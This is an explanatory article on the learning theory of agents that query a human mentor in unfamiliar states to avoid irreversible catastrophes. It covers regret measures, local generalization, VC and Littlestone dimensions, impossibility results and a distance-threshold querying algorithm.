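# Agents that ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and what can be guaranteed about them

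## How an agent learns by asking, and why trial and error is not enough

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its situation and chooses what to do, such as a program that steers a car or moves a surgical instrument. Many agents keep learning while they work, usually by trial and error, which means trying their options, observing how each turns out and favouring the better ones afterwards. This is a poor way to learn about anything that can kill a patient or wreck a vehicle. An alternative is to give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted program that will show, on request, what it would do in the agent's place. The agent acts alone in situations similar to ones the mentor has already handled, and asks for help in the others.

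Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, have in mind settings where a human is already present, such as a doctor who oversees AI surgeons or a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. An occasional request adds little to that person's work. The difficulty is getting the agent to ask only occasionally but still ask when it matters.

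### The asking loop

Suppose a delivery robot carries supplies through the basement of a hospital. At every junction it can turn left or right. Most turns eventually lead to a ward, but at a few junctions one turn leads to an open stairwell. A technician upstairs can see the robot's camera feed and answers when the robot calls.

The robot's *state* is its representation of its situation at one time step, consisting of the camera image, its position and its load. A detail missing from the state, such as a wet floor the camera cannot detect, cannot influence which action the robot chooses. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The technician has a policy too, even if she could never write it down, and a *query* is one request to see the action her policy takes in the current state. The *time horizon*, written T, is the number of steps over which the robot is judged, for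 example 10,000 junctions.

Much of the theory describes the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. For example, turning left at the laundry might bring the robot to the ward corridor 99 times in 100 and leave it stuck against a trolley the other time. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

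Getting stuck against a trolley wastes a few minutes, but falling down the stairwell is an *irreversible error*, which no later good behaviour can make up for. Papers on the subject also call such an error a catastrophe, whatever its scale. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) counts a serious medical error or a discriminatory prison sentence as one.

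With these terms the loop is short:

1. The robot observes its state.
2. It compares this state with the ones the technician has already answered, and judges whether it is familiar.
3. If the state is familiar, the robot chooses an action by itself.
4. If the state is unfamiliar, the robot sends a query, the technician shows the action she would take, and the robot carries it out.
5. The robot stores the state together with the answer, so that a similar junction counts as familiar from then on.

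The answer holds very little information. It is one action for one state, with no explanation, no ranking of the alternatives and no word on how bad the other turn would have been. In the model of Plaut and colleagues the agent gets no other feedback at all, not even a reward for what it did. Their reason is that the reward they care about is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and nobody observes that probability, only whether the catastrophe happened. A robot that rolls past the edge of the stairwell with an inch to spare receives no reading that says "30 per cent". (They grant that an agent might sometimes detect a close call.)

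Almost everything depends on step 2. No two camera images are identical, so the robot can't finish learning by asking once in each state. It has to apply an answer from one junction to others that look like it, and this works only where similar junctions call for similar turns. An agent that has a mentor but no sound way to judge whether a situation is familiar will either ask all the time or fail to ask at the stairwell.

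### The Heaven or Hell problem

A typical theoretical guarantee for trial-and-error learning is that the learner's total shortfall against the best available policy grows roughly as the square root of T, the number of decisions. If each unit of shortfall is one wrong turn, the robot makes about 100 wrong turns in 10,000 junctions and about 1,000 in a million. The error rate drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it keeps falling toward zero as the run gets longer. This is reassuring as long as a wrong turn only means a detour. But if the fortieth wrong turn takes the robot down the stairwell, it never reaches the later junctions where its error rate was supposed to improve.

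Plaut and colleagues present the simplest case of this problem, which they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent starts in a state with two possible actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is always high, and the other leads to Hell, where it is always low. The agent can never leave either one. It has tried neither action and can't observe any difference between them.

Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1, each step in Hell gives 0, the horizon is 1,000 steps, and the first step gives the same reward whichever way the robot turns. Now imagine two basements that look identical to the robot. Heaven is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. The robot cannot tell which basement it is in until after it turns, when it is too late to switch, so it turns left with the same probability p in both. Its expected loss is 999(1 − p) in the first basement and 999p in the second.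 These add up to 999, so whatever p is, in at least one basement the robot expects to lose at least 499.5, half of what it could have gained. This minimum grows with the horizon, and is about half a million for a million steps.

Suppose the robot can also park instead of choosing a turn. A parked robot never falls, but it never delivers anything either, so in both basements it gives up all the reward that the correct turn would have brought. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) describes the two dangers as "Bayesian paranoia" and traps, and makes the point more generally. If an action is a trap in some possible worlds and necessary for the best result in others, and nothing observable distinguishes these worlds beforehand, then no agent can guarantee the best result.

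One query solves the problem. The technician knows the basement and turns left, the robot turns left after her, and the expected loss is zero. The robot has learned something that it could have learned by exploring only if it risked a fall, though it has not become better at exploring.

### How other work avoids the problem

Most learning theory deals with Hell by assuming that it does not exist, or that the agent already knows where it is.

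The simplest method is to divide the agent's life into episodes and reset it to the start state after each one, so that Hell lasts at most until the end of the episode. This assumes that something can restore both the agent and its surroundings. A simulator can do this easily. In the hospital, a reset means replacing the robot, and no reset is possible if the old robot hit a nurse as it fell down the stairs.

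Another approach is to assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. In a "communicating" MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always leave Hell and loses only the time it takes to get out. But this assumes that there are no traps in places the agent has not yet visited, and whether there are is close to what we wanted to find out.

Some guarantees make the same assumption less visibly, in how they score the agent. They compare it with a reference policy only on the states that the agent itself reached, so the score doesn't reflect whether the reference policy would have reached better ones. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that enters Hell does very well on this measure, because all actions there are equally bad and so it makes no further mistakes. The first thing to check in a guarantee of near-optimal behaviour in a dangerous environment is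 whether it scores the agent this way.

A smaller body of work allows for catastrophes and gives the agent enough knowledge to avoid them. It mostly uses constrained MDPs, in which the agent must earn reward while keeping a safety cost within a limit. In some of this work, the agent knows the exact safety rule from the start. In other work, it starts with a policy that is safe with a margin to spare, observes the safety cost as it acts, and gets periodic resets. These methods all depend on someone having already identified the danger. That is reasonable for a stairwell, where fitting a drop sensor would work better than hiring a technician to answer calls, but known rules don't help with hazards that nobody foresaw.

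An agent could also do all its learning in a laboratory, where it can be reset and repaired, before being released, but Plaut and colleagues say that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after release, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. They don't prove that new situations are inevitable, and a robot that never leaves one basement may be an exception, but the claim is hard to dispute for a car on public roads.

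Relying on a mentor is also an assumption. The paper acknowledges that its own approach is not immune to the Heaven or Hell problem, and offers the mentor as a complement to the usual assumptions. The approach assumes that the mentor knows which turn is safe and answers before the robot has to move. Still, a hospital can check whether it has such a person on duty, while it can't check in the same way that its basement contains no traps.

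### What counts as success

Plaut and colleagues require an agent to meet two aims. It should do nearly as well as the mentor, with an average shortfall per step, called regret, that goes to zero as the time horizon grows. It should also become *self-sufficient*, meaning that the share of steps on which it queries the mentor goes to zero as well.

Either aim is easy to achieve if the other is ignored. A robot that calls the technician at every junction does exactly as well as she would, but saves her no work. If it never calls, it needs none of her time but will fall down the stairwell when it gets there. Between these extremes, a robot that asks more readily is safer but interrupts her more. Plaut and colleagues do not combine the two aims into a single score, because it is unclear how many queries a given amount of lost reward is worth.

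Both aims are weaker than they may sound. Self-sufficiency requires the agent to ask less often, but it can keep asking. A robot that sends 500 queries over 10,000 junctions and 2,000 over 100,000 has cut its query rate from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, though the technician has answered four times as many calls. The first aim is for the agent to perform as well as the mentor, who may be mediocre. If the technician always takes the long way round to the wards, a robot that does the same has fully met that aim.

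### Asking and being stopped

Instead of waiting to be asked, the technician could watch the robot at every junction and stop it whenever it is about to do something terrible. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes such an arrangement in a small grid, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for entering a lava pit. At each step the human checks the move the agent has chosen. If it leads into lava, the human blocks it, leaving the agent where it was, and gives the agent a penalty at least as large as the lava's. The agent becomes less likely to try that move again, though it receives no sign that a person stepped in.

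The human need not be perfect for this to work. Suppose her estimate of the long-run value of each action is off by at most β. If she blocks every action that she rates more than 2β below her favourite, she never blocks the best action, and no action that she lets through is more than 4β worse than the best. With β at 5 points, she blocks whatever looks more than 10 points worse, and the worst choice left to the agent costs 20, so a loss of 200 cannot get past her. (The bound applies to each choice separately, and a long run of poor but permitted choices can add up to more.)

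Intervention is attractive because the agent doesn't need to recognize its own ignorance. The human treats it as a black box, so it can use any learning algorithm. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent cannot ask the human informative questions. Intervention also takes a great deal of the human's attention, since the human checks all 10,000 moves in 10,000 steps, however much the agent has learned. Abel and colleagues found this burden heavy enough that they replaced the human with a program written by someone who knew the task.

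The two arrangements also fail for different reasons. A watcher misses a danger when she looks away or reacts too slowly. An agent that asks for help fails when it mistakes a new state for a familiar one, because it then sends no query and nobody is watching. A backup driver can do both jobs, answering the car's requests and taking the wheel unprompted, but the guarantees for asking agents are based only on the answers.

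The earliest research on learners with a human trainer left it to the trainer to intervene. In *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992), a person watched the learner and supplied an action whenever he or she thought it necessary. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), the learner asked for help, either at a steady rate or when all its available actions seemed to have nearly the same value. The second rule worked badly in mazes, where the actions really do have nearly the same value. Later work often had the learner ask when a state was novel, mainly to make learning faster on a limited budget of advice. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) pointed out that a learner that has spent time alone finds its surroundings familiar and stops asking, even if what it taught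 itself was poor. The paper therefore measured novelty against the states on which the learner had received advice, as step 2 of the loop also does. When Kosoy looked back at the literature around Clouse's setting, it seemed to offer few theoretical results.

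## Stating the guarantee and the assumptions it needs

To prove something about an agent that asks for help, we first have to decide how to score it. We must choose which states count and whether to add or multiply the results of the steps. Both choices affect what a good score guarantees.

### Whose states count

Write sₜ for the robot's state at step t, aₜ for the action it takes there, m(s) for the action the technician would take in state s, and r for the reward. One way to measure regret is to follow the robot and check, in each state it reaches, how much more the technician's action would have earned:

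regret on the agent's states = expected value of [ Σ r(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The other way needs two robots that start in the same place. The technician steers one of them for all T steps while the other steers itself. If uₜ is the state of her robot at step t, then

regret against the mentor's states = expected value of [ Σ r(uₜ, m(uₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If the robot in a 1,000-step Heaven or Hell problem enters Hell when the technician would have entered Heaven, the first formula gives a regret of zero, because it puts the technician in Hell too. The second gives 999. Plaut and colleagues use the second whenever the agent's task is to earn reward.

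The two formulas agree when the agent's actions do not affect which states come next. For example, if a program reads X-rays in the order they arrive, misreading one scan does not change the next. The first formula is fair for such a program, and it is also easier to work with because it does not require calculating where the mentor would have ended up.

Plaut and colleagues keep the first formula for the narrower task of avoiding catastrophe but replace the reward. The new payoff μₜ(s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s at step t, avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The turn into Hell now has a payoff of 0 and the turn into Heaven a payoff of 1, so the robot loses a full point as soon as it turns into Hell, and what happens afterwards no longer affects the score.

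### Adding payoffs or multiplying them

Each payoff is the probability of surviving that step, given survival up to it, so the probability of surviving the whole run is the product of all T payoffs. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even if the risks at different steps depend on each other. A robot with a payoff of 0.9999 at each of 10,000 junctions has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing the run, even though its payoffs sum to 9,999 out of a possible 10,000.

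Plaut and colleagues therefore define *multiplicative regret* with the product, and take logarithms:

multiplicative regret = expected value of [ log Π μₜ(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − log Π μₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

If the technician's actions would give a 99 per cent chance of survival and the robot's give 97 per cent, the regret is log(0.99/0.97), or about 0.02. The simple difference between the two chances is also 0.02. The two measures diverge when the technician's own chance of survival is low. If her chance is 1 per cent and the robot's is a hundredth of that, the difference is less than 0.01, which makes the robot look successful, but the logarithmic regret is 4.6.

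In the paper on avoiding catastrophe, the definition requires the mentor's payoff never to fall below some positive number, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The mentor therefore never takes an action certain to end in disaster. The agent's payoff has no such minimum, and the agent's regret is infinite if it ever takes such an action.

*Additive regret* has the same form, with sums in place of the logarithms of products. Plaut and colleagues interpret it as the total amount of irreversible damage. This suits harm that comes in pieces, as when a hospital with fifty robots loses one and still has forty-nine. When all payoffs are close to 1, the two measures nearly agree, because a drop from 1 to 0.999 lowers the sum by 0.001 and the logarithm of the product by almost the same amount. Whether either measure protects the robot depends on how small the regret has to be.

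### Why the total has to go to zero

The usual goal in learning theory is *sublinear* regret, which means that the total grows more slowly than T, so the average per step goes to zero. If each wrong turn carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall, the earlier learner, which makes 100 wrong turns in 10,000 junctions and 1,000 in a million, has an additive regret of 1 in the short run and 10 in the long one. The average per junction drops from 0.0001 to 0.00001, which meets the goal, but the chance of finishing without a fall also drops, from 37 per cent to about 0.004 per cent.

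The theorem has to guarantee *subconstant* regret, meaning a total that goes to zero as T grows. Even a total that stops growing isn't enough, because if it stays at 1, a longer run leaves the robot with the same 37 per cent.

The claim that total regret shrinks as T grows compares separate runs of different lengths, each with an agent set up for that length. T is the total number of steps in a run, not the number taken so far. Within a single run, regret can't shrink if the mentor's action is always at least as good as the agent's, because each step either adds to the regret or leaves it unchanged. An agent with a million steps ahead of it has to be more careful from the first step than an agent with ten thousand.

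As an invented example, suppose the robot makes √T mistakes in a run of T steps. Suppose also that it can cap the risk of any single mistake at c by asking for help more readily, and that this takes about 1/c queries.

- With T = 10,000 and a cap of 0.001, it makes 100 mistakes and its total regret is at most 0.1. It sends about 1,000 queries, one for every ten steps.
- With T = 1,000,000 and the same cap, it makes 1,000 mistakes and the total can reach 1.
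- With T = 1,000,000 and a cap of about 0.00003, the total is at most about 0.03. It sends some 32,000 queries, or about one for every thirty steps.

The last robot is safer over its whole run than the first and burdens the mentor less per step. The formula T^(−3/4) gives the cap for each of these two robots.

This requires someone to know T in advance, at least roughly. Plaut and colleagues remark that a standard method removes this need by having the agent guess a short horizon and double the guess each time the run outlasts it. That works for regret that is allowed to grow, but it is hard to see how it could preserve a total regret that goes to zero. An agent that doesn't know T behaves the same in its first hundred steps whatever T turns out to be, so any risk it takes there stays in the total. Needing to know T hardly matters for a surgical robot with a planned number of operations,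 but it matters more for a car that will stay on the road until it is scrapped.

### Similar states need similar answers

An agent that asks seldom has to reuse answers, and the assumption that allows this is *local generalization*. For some number L, all states s and s′ and every step t,

| μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two states, each written as a list of n numbers. The left side compares the mentor's action for s with the one she would give for s′, when both are taken in s. So the formula limits what the robot loses by using the answer for one junction at another. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, its chance of getting past the second junction safely falls by at most half a percentage point.

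The technician may still switch abruptly from left to right between two similar junctions. Local generalization requires only that near the switch it makes little difference which way the robot goes. Lipschitz continuity, a more familiar condition, limits how fast the payoff of a single action changes between states. If the mentor always takes the best action, Lipschitz continuity with constant L implies local generalization with constant 2L. Suppose states s and s′ are a distance d apart. The mentor's action for s′ has a payoff at most Ld lower in s than in s′. In s′ it is the best action, so its payoff there is at least as high as that of the mentor's action for s. The payoff of the mentor's action for s is, in turn, at most Ld lower in s′ than in s. Using the mentor's action for s′ in s therefore lowers the payoff by at most 2Ld.

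Whether the assumption holds depends on which numbers describe the state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on X-rays, alike in density and location. Their cancer risk is probably about the same, so if the doctor ignored the first, a program can ignore the second with little risk. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, the loss is at most 0.005.

Now suppose the risk jumps just above 3 mm, so that ignoring any larger spot incurs a loss of 0.2. Then spots of 3 mm and 3.01 mm need an L of at least 20, spots of 3 mm and 3.001 mm need at least 200, and no finite L is enough for all pairs. The problem is that the encoding represents size as a single number. If we add a second number that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 1 for larger ones, spots on either side of the threshold are at least 1 apart, however close their sizes. An L of about 0.2 is then enough, and the program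 no longer treats the larger spot as a copy of the smaller one.

Repairs like this make the assumption easier to defend than it first looks, because the numbers can describe anything about the situation, not only its physical measurements. But somebody has to know that 3 mm matters, or that has to be learned from data. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent needs neither L nor the encoding, only the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant state that the mentor has answered. They consider this easier to supply than a full encoding, though "far from trivial". The distances still have to be the right ones. A program that measures spots by size alone will treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar, even if a better encoding exists.

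### A mentor whose policy is simple enough to learn

Local generalization limits how bad one mistake can be. To limit the number of mistakes, the theory assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a *policy class* Π, a set of policies that the agent knows in advance. Suppose the robot's state is a single number between 0 and 1, the brightness of the corridor on the left. Π might contain every policy that turns left if the brightness is above some cutoff and right otherwise. If the technician instead decides by whether the floor is wet, her policy isn't in Π and the guarantee no longer applies. A policy in Π need not be a good one. The theory also assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, so a technician who changes hers halfway through the run violates that assumption.

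A class that contains every policy would be useless, because an answer in one state would rule out nothing in other states. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how close a class comes to that. It is the size of the largest set of states for which Π contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions. (With more than two actions, the agent can learn to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each.) For cutoffs it is 1, because a single corridor can get either answer, but no cutoff sends the robot left in the darker of two corridors and right in the brighter one. For policies that turn left inside one interval of brightness and right outside it, the VC dimension is 2, because no interval includes the darkest and brightest of three corridors but leaves out the middle one.

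A finite VC dimension is enough when the states are well spread out, but not when an adversary picks each state to force a mistake. With the cutoff class, the adversary first presents a corridor of brightness 0.5. Whatever the robot answers, some cutoffs make it wrong. The adversary keeps only those cutoffs and next presents a corridor whose brightness is the midpoint of their range. After 20 rounds the robot has made 20 mistakes, and the remaining cutoffs still fill an interval about a millionth wide, so the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever.

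The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. For cutoffs it is infinite. For a class of 1,024 policies it is at most 10, because the learner can follow the majority of the policies consistent with the answers so far, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that if the dimension is a finite number d, a learner that hears the right answer after each step can limit itself to at most d mistakes in the whole run.

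Since a class as simple as the cutoffs fails this test, the theory offers an alternative, which is to restrict the adversary and keep the VC dimension. The adversary then chooses only a probability distribution for the next state, and the distribution must be *smooth*. For a number σ between 0 and 1, and a fixed baseline distribution β such as the uniform one, every region X of the state space must satisfy

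probability of X ≤ β(X) / σ

With σ = 0.1, a region covering 1 per cent of the space can get at most 10 per cent of the probability. With σ = 1, every state comes from the baseline, and as σ approaches zero, the limit on the adversary disappears. The adversary can't keep the cutoff game going under this rule, because after 20 rounds it has to hit an interval a millionth wide, and with σ = 0.1 its chance of doing so is at most 1 in 100,000. The number of mistakes is then at most a constant times (d log T + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of steps. For cutoffs, d = 1, so with a million steps and σ = 0.1 the expression in brackets is about 24.

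Smoothness is a strong assumption for anything that moves continuously, even when no adversary is choosing the inputs. Suppose a robot in a corridor 100 metres long records its position every tenth of a second and moves at most 10 centimetres in between. Its next position lies within a 20-centimetre stretch, or 0.2 per cent of the corridor, so against a uniform baseline σ is at most 0.002 and 1/σ is at least 500. With three coordinates that each change this slowly, 1/σ is at least 125 million. A different baseline can help if the robot spends most of its time in a few places. Still, the assumption fits a stream of separate patients much better than the frames of a video.

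An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states meets both aims if either the Littlestone dimension is finite, with any states at all, or the VC dimension is finite and the states are smooth. Plaut and colleagues describe these two conditions as "exactly what makes standard online learning tractable". Whether a finite VC dimension is enough against an unrestricted adversary is an open question. It is enough for cutoffs, even though ordinary online learning fails on them, because the adversary can keep forcing mistakes only by crowding the states around the cutoff, where local generalization ensures that each mistake does little harm.

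### Too few queries for an arbitrary mentor

Besides local generalization and a good mentor, the guarantee needs a limit on the policy class. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this limit, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has unbounded multiplicative regret in the worst case. This holds even in a very easy environment, where the states are independent draws from a uniform distribution and the payoffs never change.

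The proof constructs a basement where the safe turns follow no pattern. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into f equal sections. In each section a coin toss decides whether left or right is the safe turn, and the technician knows all the results. The safe turn has a payoff of 1. The other turn has a payoff of 1 at the section's edges, falling to a minimum of 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint.

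The dip is as deep as local generalization allows. Any state with a different answer lies beyond the edge of the section, so the loss in a state is at most L times its distance from that edge. Because both turns are perfectly safe at the edges, a separate coin toss can decide the correct turn in each section. An answer in one section then carries no information about the others, and the robot can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

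The number of sections has to be between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there are fewer sections than queries, the robot can ask once in each and never guess. If there are as many sections as steps, the dips are so shallow that a robot with L = 1 has a better than 60 per cent chance of survival even if it takes the wrong turn at every step. In between, the robot can't ask about every section, and each mistake still lowers its chance of survival enough to matter.

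With L = 1, a run of 10,000 steps has √T = 100 queries and T to the power 3/4 = 1,000 sections. The robot can learn the answer in at most 100 sections and guesses in the other 900, which cover about 9,000 steps. About 4,500 of those guesses are wrong. The deepest dip is 1/2,000, and the average loss across a section is half that, 1/4,000. The losses add up to 4,500/4,000, or 1.125, and since each is tiny, the chance of surviving them all is about e to the power −1.125, or 32 per cent. The same calculation for a run a hundred times as long gives the second column.

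| | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sections | 1,000 | about 31,600 |
| Wrong turns | about 4,500 | about 484,000 |
| Average loss per wrong turn | 1/4,000 | about 1/126,500 |
| Sum of the losses | 1.125 | about 3.83 |
| Agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe | 32% | 2% |
| Mentor's chance | 100% | 100% |

Each wrong turn is far less dangerous in the longer run, and the average loss per step falls from about 0.0001 to about 0.000004. By the standard of average regret this robot is learning nicely. (The published proof uses looser constants than this calculation, so it guarantees the collapse only for much longer runs.)

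The coin tosses are independent, and the figures are averages over all their possible results. At least one particular basement must be at least as bad as the average, which is enough to prove a worst-case theorem. According to the published paper's abstract, an algorithm is "nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe" unless it keeps asking at a linear rate, meaning in a fixed share of all steps.

A hospital should worry about this more if its dangers follow few patterns. The policies in the construction have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, because they can give any combination of answers to a set of states taken one from each section. The number of sections grows without limit as T grows. The construction is very different from the work of a technician who follows a few general rules, and closer to driving on roads where every bend has its own unrelated, hidden hazard.

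### Few mistakes, each of them fatal

Plaut and colleagues prove a companion result for the opposite case, with an easily learned policy class and no local generalization. The policy class is the set of intervals, which has VC dimension 2, and the states are again independent and uniform. An ordinary online learner makes very few mistakes under these conditions, but without local generalization a mistake can be arbitrarily bad. The proof therefore sets the payoff to 1 when the agent does what the mentor would do and to 0 otherwise, which makes the first deviation fatal.

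Divide the range into 1,000 sections as before, and let the technician turn left in one of them, chosen at random, and right in the other 999. With 100 queries in 10,000 steps, the robot has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever asking in the special section. If it hasn't asked there, it can't tell which section is special. A robot that always turns right where it hasn't asked dies on its first visit to the special section, and it will almost certainly go there, since about ten visits are expected in 10,000 steps. A robot that tries a left turn in some section where it hasn't asked is wrong at least 899 times in 900. Either way, the robot's chance of survival is about 10 per cent at most. For a million steps, with 1,000 queries and about 31,600 sections, the limit is about 3 per cent.

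This technician's policy takes one sentence to describe, but the robot still fails. It has no way to tell that a section is special before reaching it, and generalizing from the sections on either side leads it to the wrong answer. The 3 mm spot posed the same problem until the encoding changed. Plaut and colleagues expect that some assumption will always be needed to deal with this problem. They name Bayesian inference over possible worlds as a candidate to replace local generalization, though they avoided it because the calculations quickly become too large.

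## Asking when a state is far from any the mentor has answered

An agent that reuses answers only in nearby states loses little each time it is wrong, and an agent that learns the mentor's policy from a simple class of policies is rarely wrong. The two impossibility results show that neither property alone is enough. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues combine them in a short algorithm. At every step, a *default learner* proposes an action. This learner can be any program that learns the mentor's policy well when mistakes do little harm. The agent takes the proposed action if the mentor has already given the same one in a nearby state, and otherwise asks the mentor.

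### The algorithm step by step

Before the run, someone chooses two numbers, the familiarity threshold ε and the expected number of random checks, k. The agent begins with an empty store of answers and then repeats these steps T times:

1. The agent observes its state.
2. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability k/T.
3. The default learner proposes an action.
4. The agent searches its store for states in which the mentor gave that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
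5. If the distance is more than ε, or the store holds no such state, the agent queries the mentor, takes the action she shows, and stores the state with her answer.
6. If the distance is ε or less, the agent takes the proposed action. It also queries the mentor if the coin came up heads.
7. On heads, the learner receives the mentor's answer and adjusts itself, whether the query came from step 5 or step 6.

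Step 4 ignores stored states with a different action, however close they are. If the technician turned left in a similar corridor, local generalization ensures that turning left here is nearly as good as whatever she would do, but it doesn't ensure the same for turning right.

The agent's store contains only the answers from step 5, and its learner gets only the answers from steps where the coin lands heads. Both restrictions waste information. The proof relies on the learner's restriction, because the learner's answers must be a fair sample of all steps, and answers from unfamiliar states are not. The store's restriction matters less, since the agent could also store the answers from random checks and the bounds would still hold.

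Step 6 is also odd because the robot turns right if its learner proposed right, even when a random check in a familiar state shows that the technician would turn left. The bounds hold equally well if the robot follows her answer, which a hospital would surely want.

### Six junctions

Suppose the robot's state is again the brightness of the left-hand corridor, from 0 to 1. The technician turns left if it is above 0.3 and right otherwise. The robot knows that she uses some cutoff, but not which. With ε = 0.01, part of an early run might look like this:

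| Brightness | Proposed turn | Nearest stored answer with that turn | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.620 | left | none | The robot asks, and she turns left |
| 0.210 | right | none | The robot asks, and she turns right |
| 0.625 | left | 0.620, at distance 0.005 | The robot turns left by itself |
| 0.618 | right | 0.210, at distance 0.408 | The robot asks, and she turns left |
| 0.296 | right | 0.210, at distance 0.086 | The robot asks, and she turns right |
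| 0.303 | right | 0.296, at distance 0.007 | The robot turns right by itself, wrongly |

At 0.618 the robot asks for help, although the technician has already answered "left" for a corridor only 0.002 away. The learner, which has had few lessons so far, proposed "right", and the nearest corridor in which the technician turned right is far darker. The distance test therefore makes the robot ask instead of acting on a bad proposal. The test doesn't detect that the proposal is bad, and the robot would also have asked if turning right had been correct.

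At the last junction, the test lets a mistake through. The technician would turn left at 0.303, but the robot has seen her turn right at 0.296 and copies that. The resulting loss is at most 0.007 L, and the robot gets no sign of its mistake unless the coin comes up heads.

For policies like these, the learner in the paper can keep a list of 10,000 evenly spaced cutoffs, all with equal weight at the start. It proposes "left" with a probability equal to the share of the weight on cutoffs below the current brightness. After each lesson, it multiplies the weight of every cutoff that would have given the wrong turn by 1/e, or about 0.37. For example, if the technician turns left in a lesson at brightness 0.622, the learner reduces the weight of every cutoff above 0.622.

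### Random checks limit the number of mistakes

Standard learners expect to hear the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues therefore begin with a *reduction*, a proof that converts any solution of one problem into a solution of another. Their Theorem 1 starts from a learner that makes at most R(T) mistakes in T steps if it always hears the answer, where R grows ever more slowly as T increases. If the same learner hears the answer only with probability k/T at each step, its expected number of mistakes is at most

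(T/k) · R(k)

(The theorem is more general and covers regret on any known loss. When the class contains the mentor's policy, regret on right and wrong answers is simply the number of mistakes.)

The proof starts with only the steps on which the coin came up heads. On these steps the learner plays an ordinary game of about k rounds with full feedback, so it makes at most about R(k) mistakes. The coin is independent of the states, so a smooth adversary remains smooth in this shorter game. The number of heads varies from run to run, but R grows ever more slowly, so its average over runs is at most R(k).

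The learner also makes its proposal without knowing whether the coin flip will lead to a check, so it is wrong as often on unchecked steps as on checked ones. If one step in ten is checked, the whole run contains ten times as many mistakes as the checked steps do. An adversary can cause this by repeating one hard question until the next check, which comes after ten steps on average.

For the earlier class of 1,024 policies, the limit was 10 mistakes when the agent got an answer after every step. With only 1,000 checks in 10,000 steps, the limit rises to 100, whatever states the adversary chooses. For a class of VC dimension d and σ-smooth states, the limit with k checks in T steps is a constant times (T/k) · (d log k + 1/σ).

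### The distance test limits the cost

Theorem 5 adds the distance test. Suppose the learner makes at most R mistakes in the whole run. Then the additive regret is at most

L · ε · R

If the agent asks, it takes the mentor's action and loses nothing. If it takes a proposed action that matches the mentor's, it also loses nothing. Otherwise, it takes a wrong action that the mentor has already given in a state at most ε away, and by local generalization it loses at most Lε. This happens in at most R steps.

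The learner's guarantee assumes that the robot always makes the move the learner proposes. After a query, however, the robot makes the technician's move instead, and the surroundings react to that. To handle this in the proof, Plaut and colleagues give the learner a simulated history in which the robot always followed the learner's proposals. They then show that another adversary, just as smooth, could have produced the same states against the learner playing alone, so the limit on the learner's mistakes still holds.

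The distance test needs the learner to give this bound. In a run of 10,000 steps with ε = 0.01, a robot that only copied the nearest answer could be wrong at every step, for a total of 100 L. To get this worst case below L, ε would have to be under 0.0001, and the robot might then ask at every junction.

For multiplicative regret, the bound is divided by μ₀, the lowest payoff that any action has in any state, so it applies only if no action is certain to end in disaster. The additive bound does not need this condition, and it can also be used to bound the chance of survival. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues show that when one set of payoffs is at least as high as another at every step, the difference between their products is no more than the difference between their sums. So if the total loss is at most 0.05, the robot's chance of surviving the run is at most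 five percentage points below the technician's.

The agent never observes a payoff, so its behaviour can't depend on what the payoffs are. The bound therefore holds in the same run for all payoffs that satisfy local generalization. If the hospital cares about both falls and collisions with patients, and local generalization holds for each, the robot's regret is small on both without anyone having to tell it which risk matters.

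### Counting the queries

A smaller ε makes each mistake cheaper but leads to more queries. To count them, divide them into three groups:

- The random checks number k on average.
- Some queries come from unfamiliar states in which the proposal was wrong. There are at most R of these, because each is one of the learner's mistakes.
- The rest come from unfamiliar states in which the proposal was right.

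A packing argument limits the size of this last group. Any two states in the group for which the technician answered "left" must be more than ε apart. When the robot reached the later state, it had already stored the earlier one, and the learner again proposed "left", so the later state would have counted as familiar if the two were closer. Only a limited number of points with this spacing can fit into a bounded region. With A actions, states of n numbers, and a largest distance D between any two states in the run, this group contains at most a constant times A · (D/ε)ⁿ states.

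Queried states can be within ε of each other, as when the robot asked at 0.620 and again at 0.618. Plaut and colleagues warn against the simpler claim that all queried states are more than ε apart. They count the points separately for each action, after removing the wrong proposals. Because D is the distance between states that actually occur, the space of possible states can be infinite.

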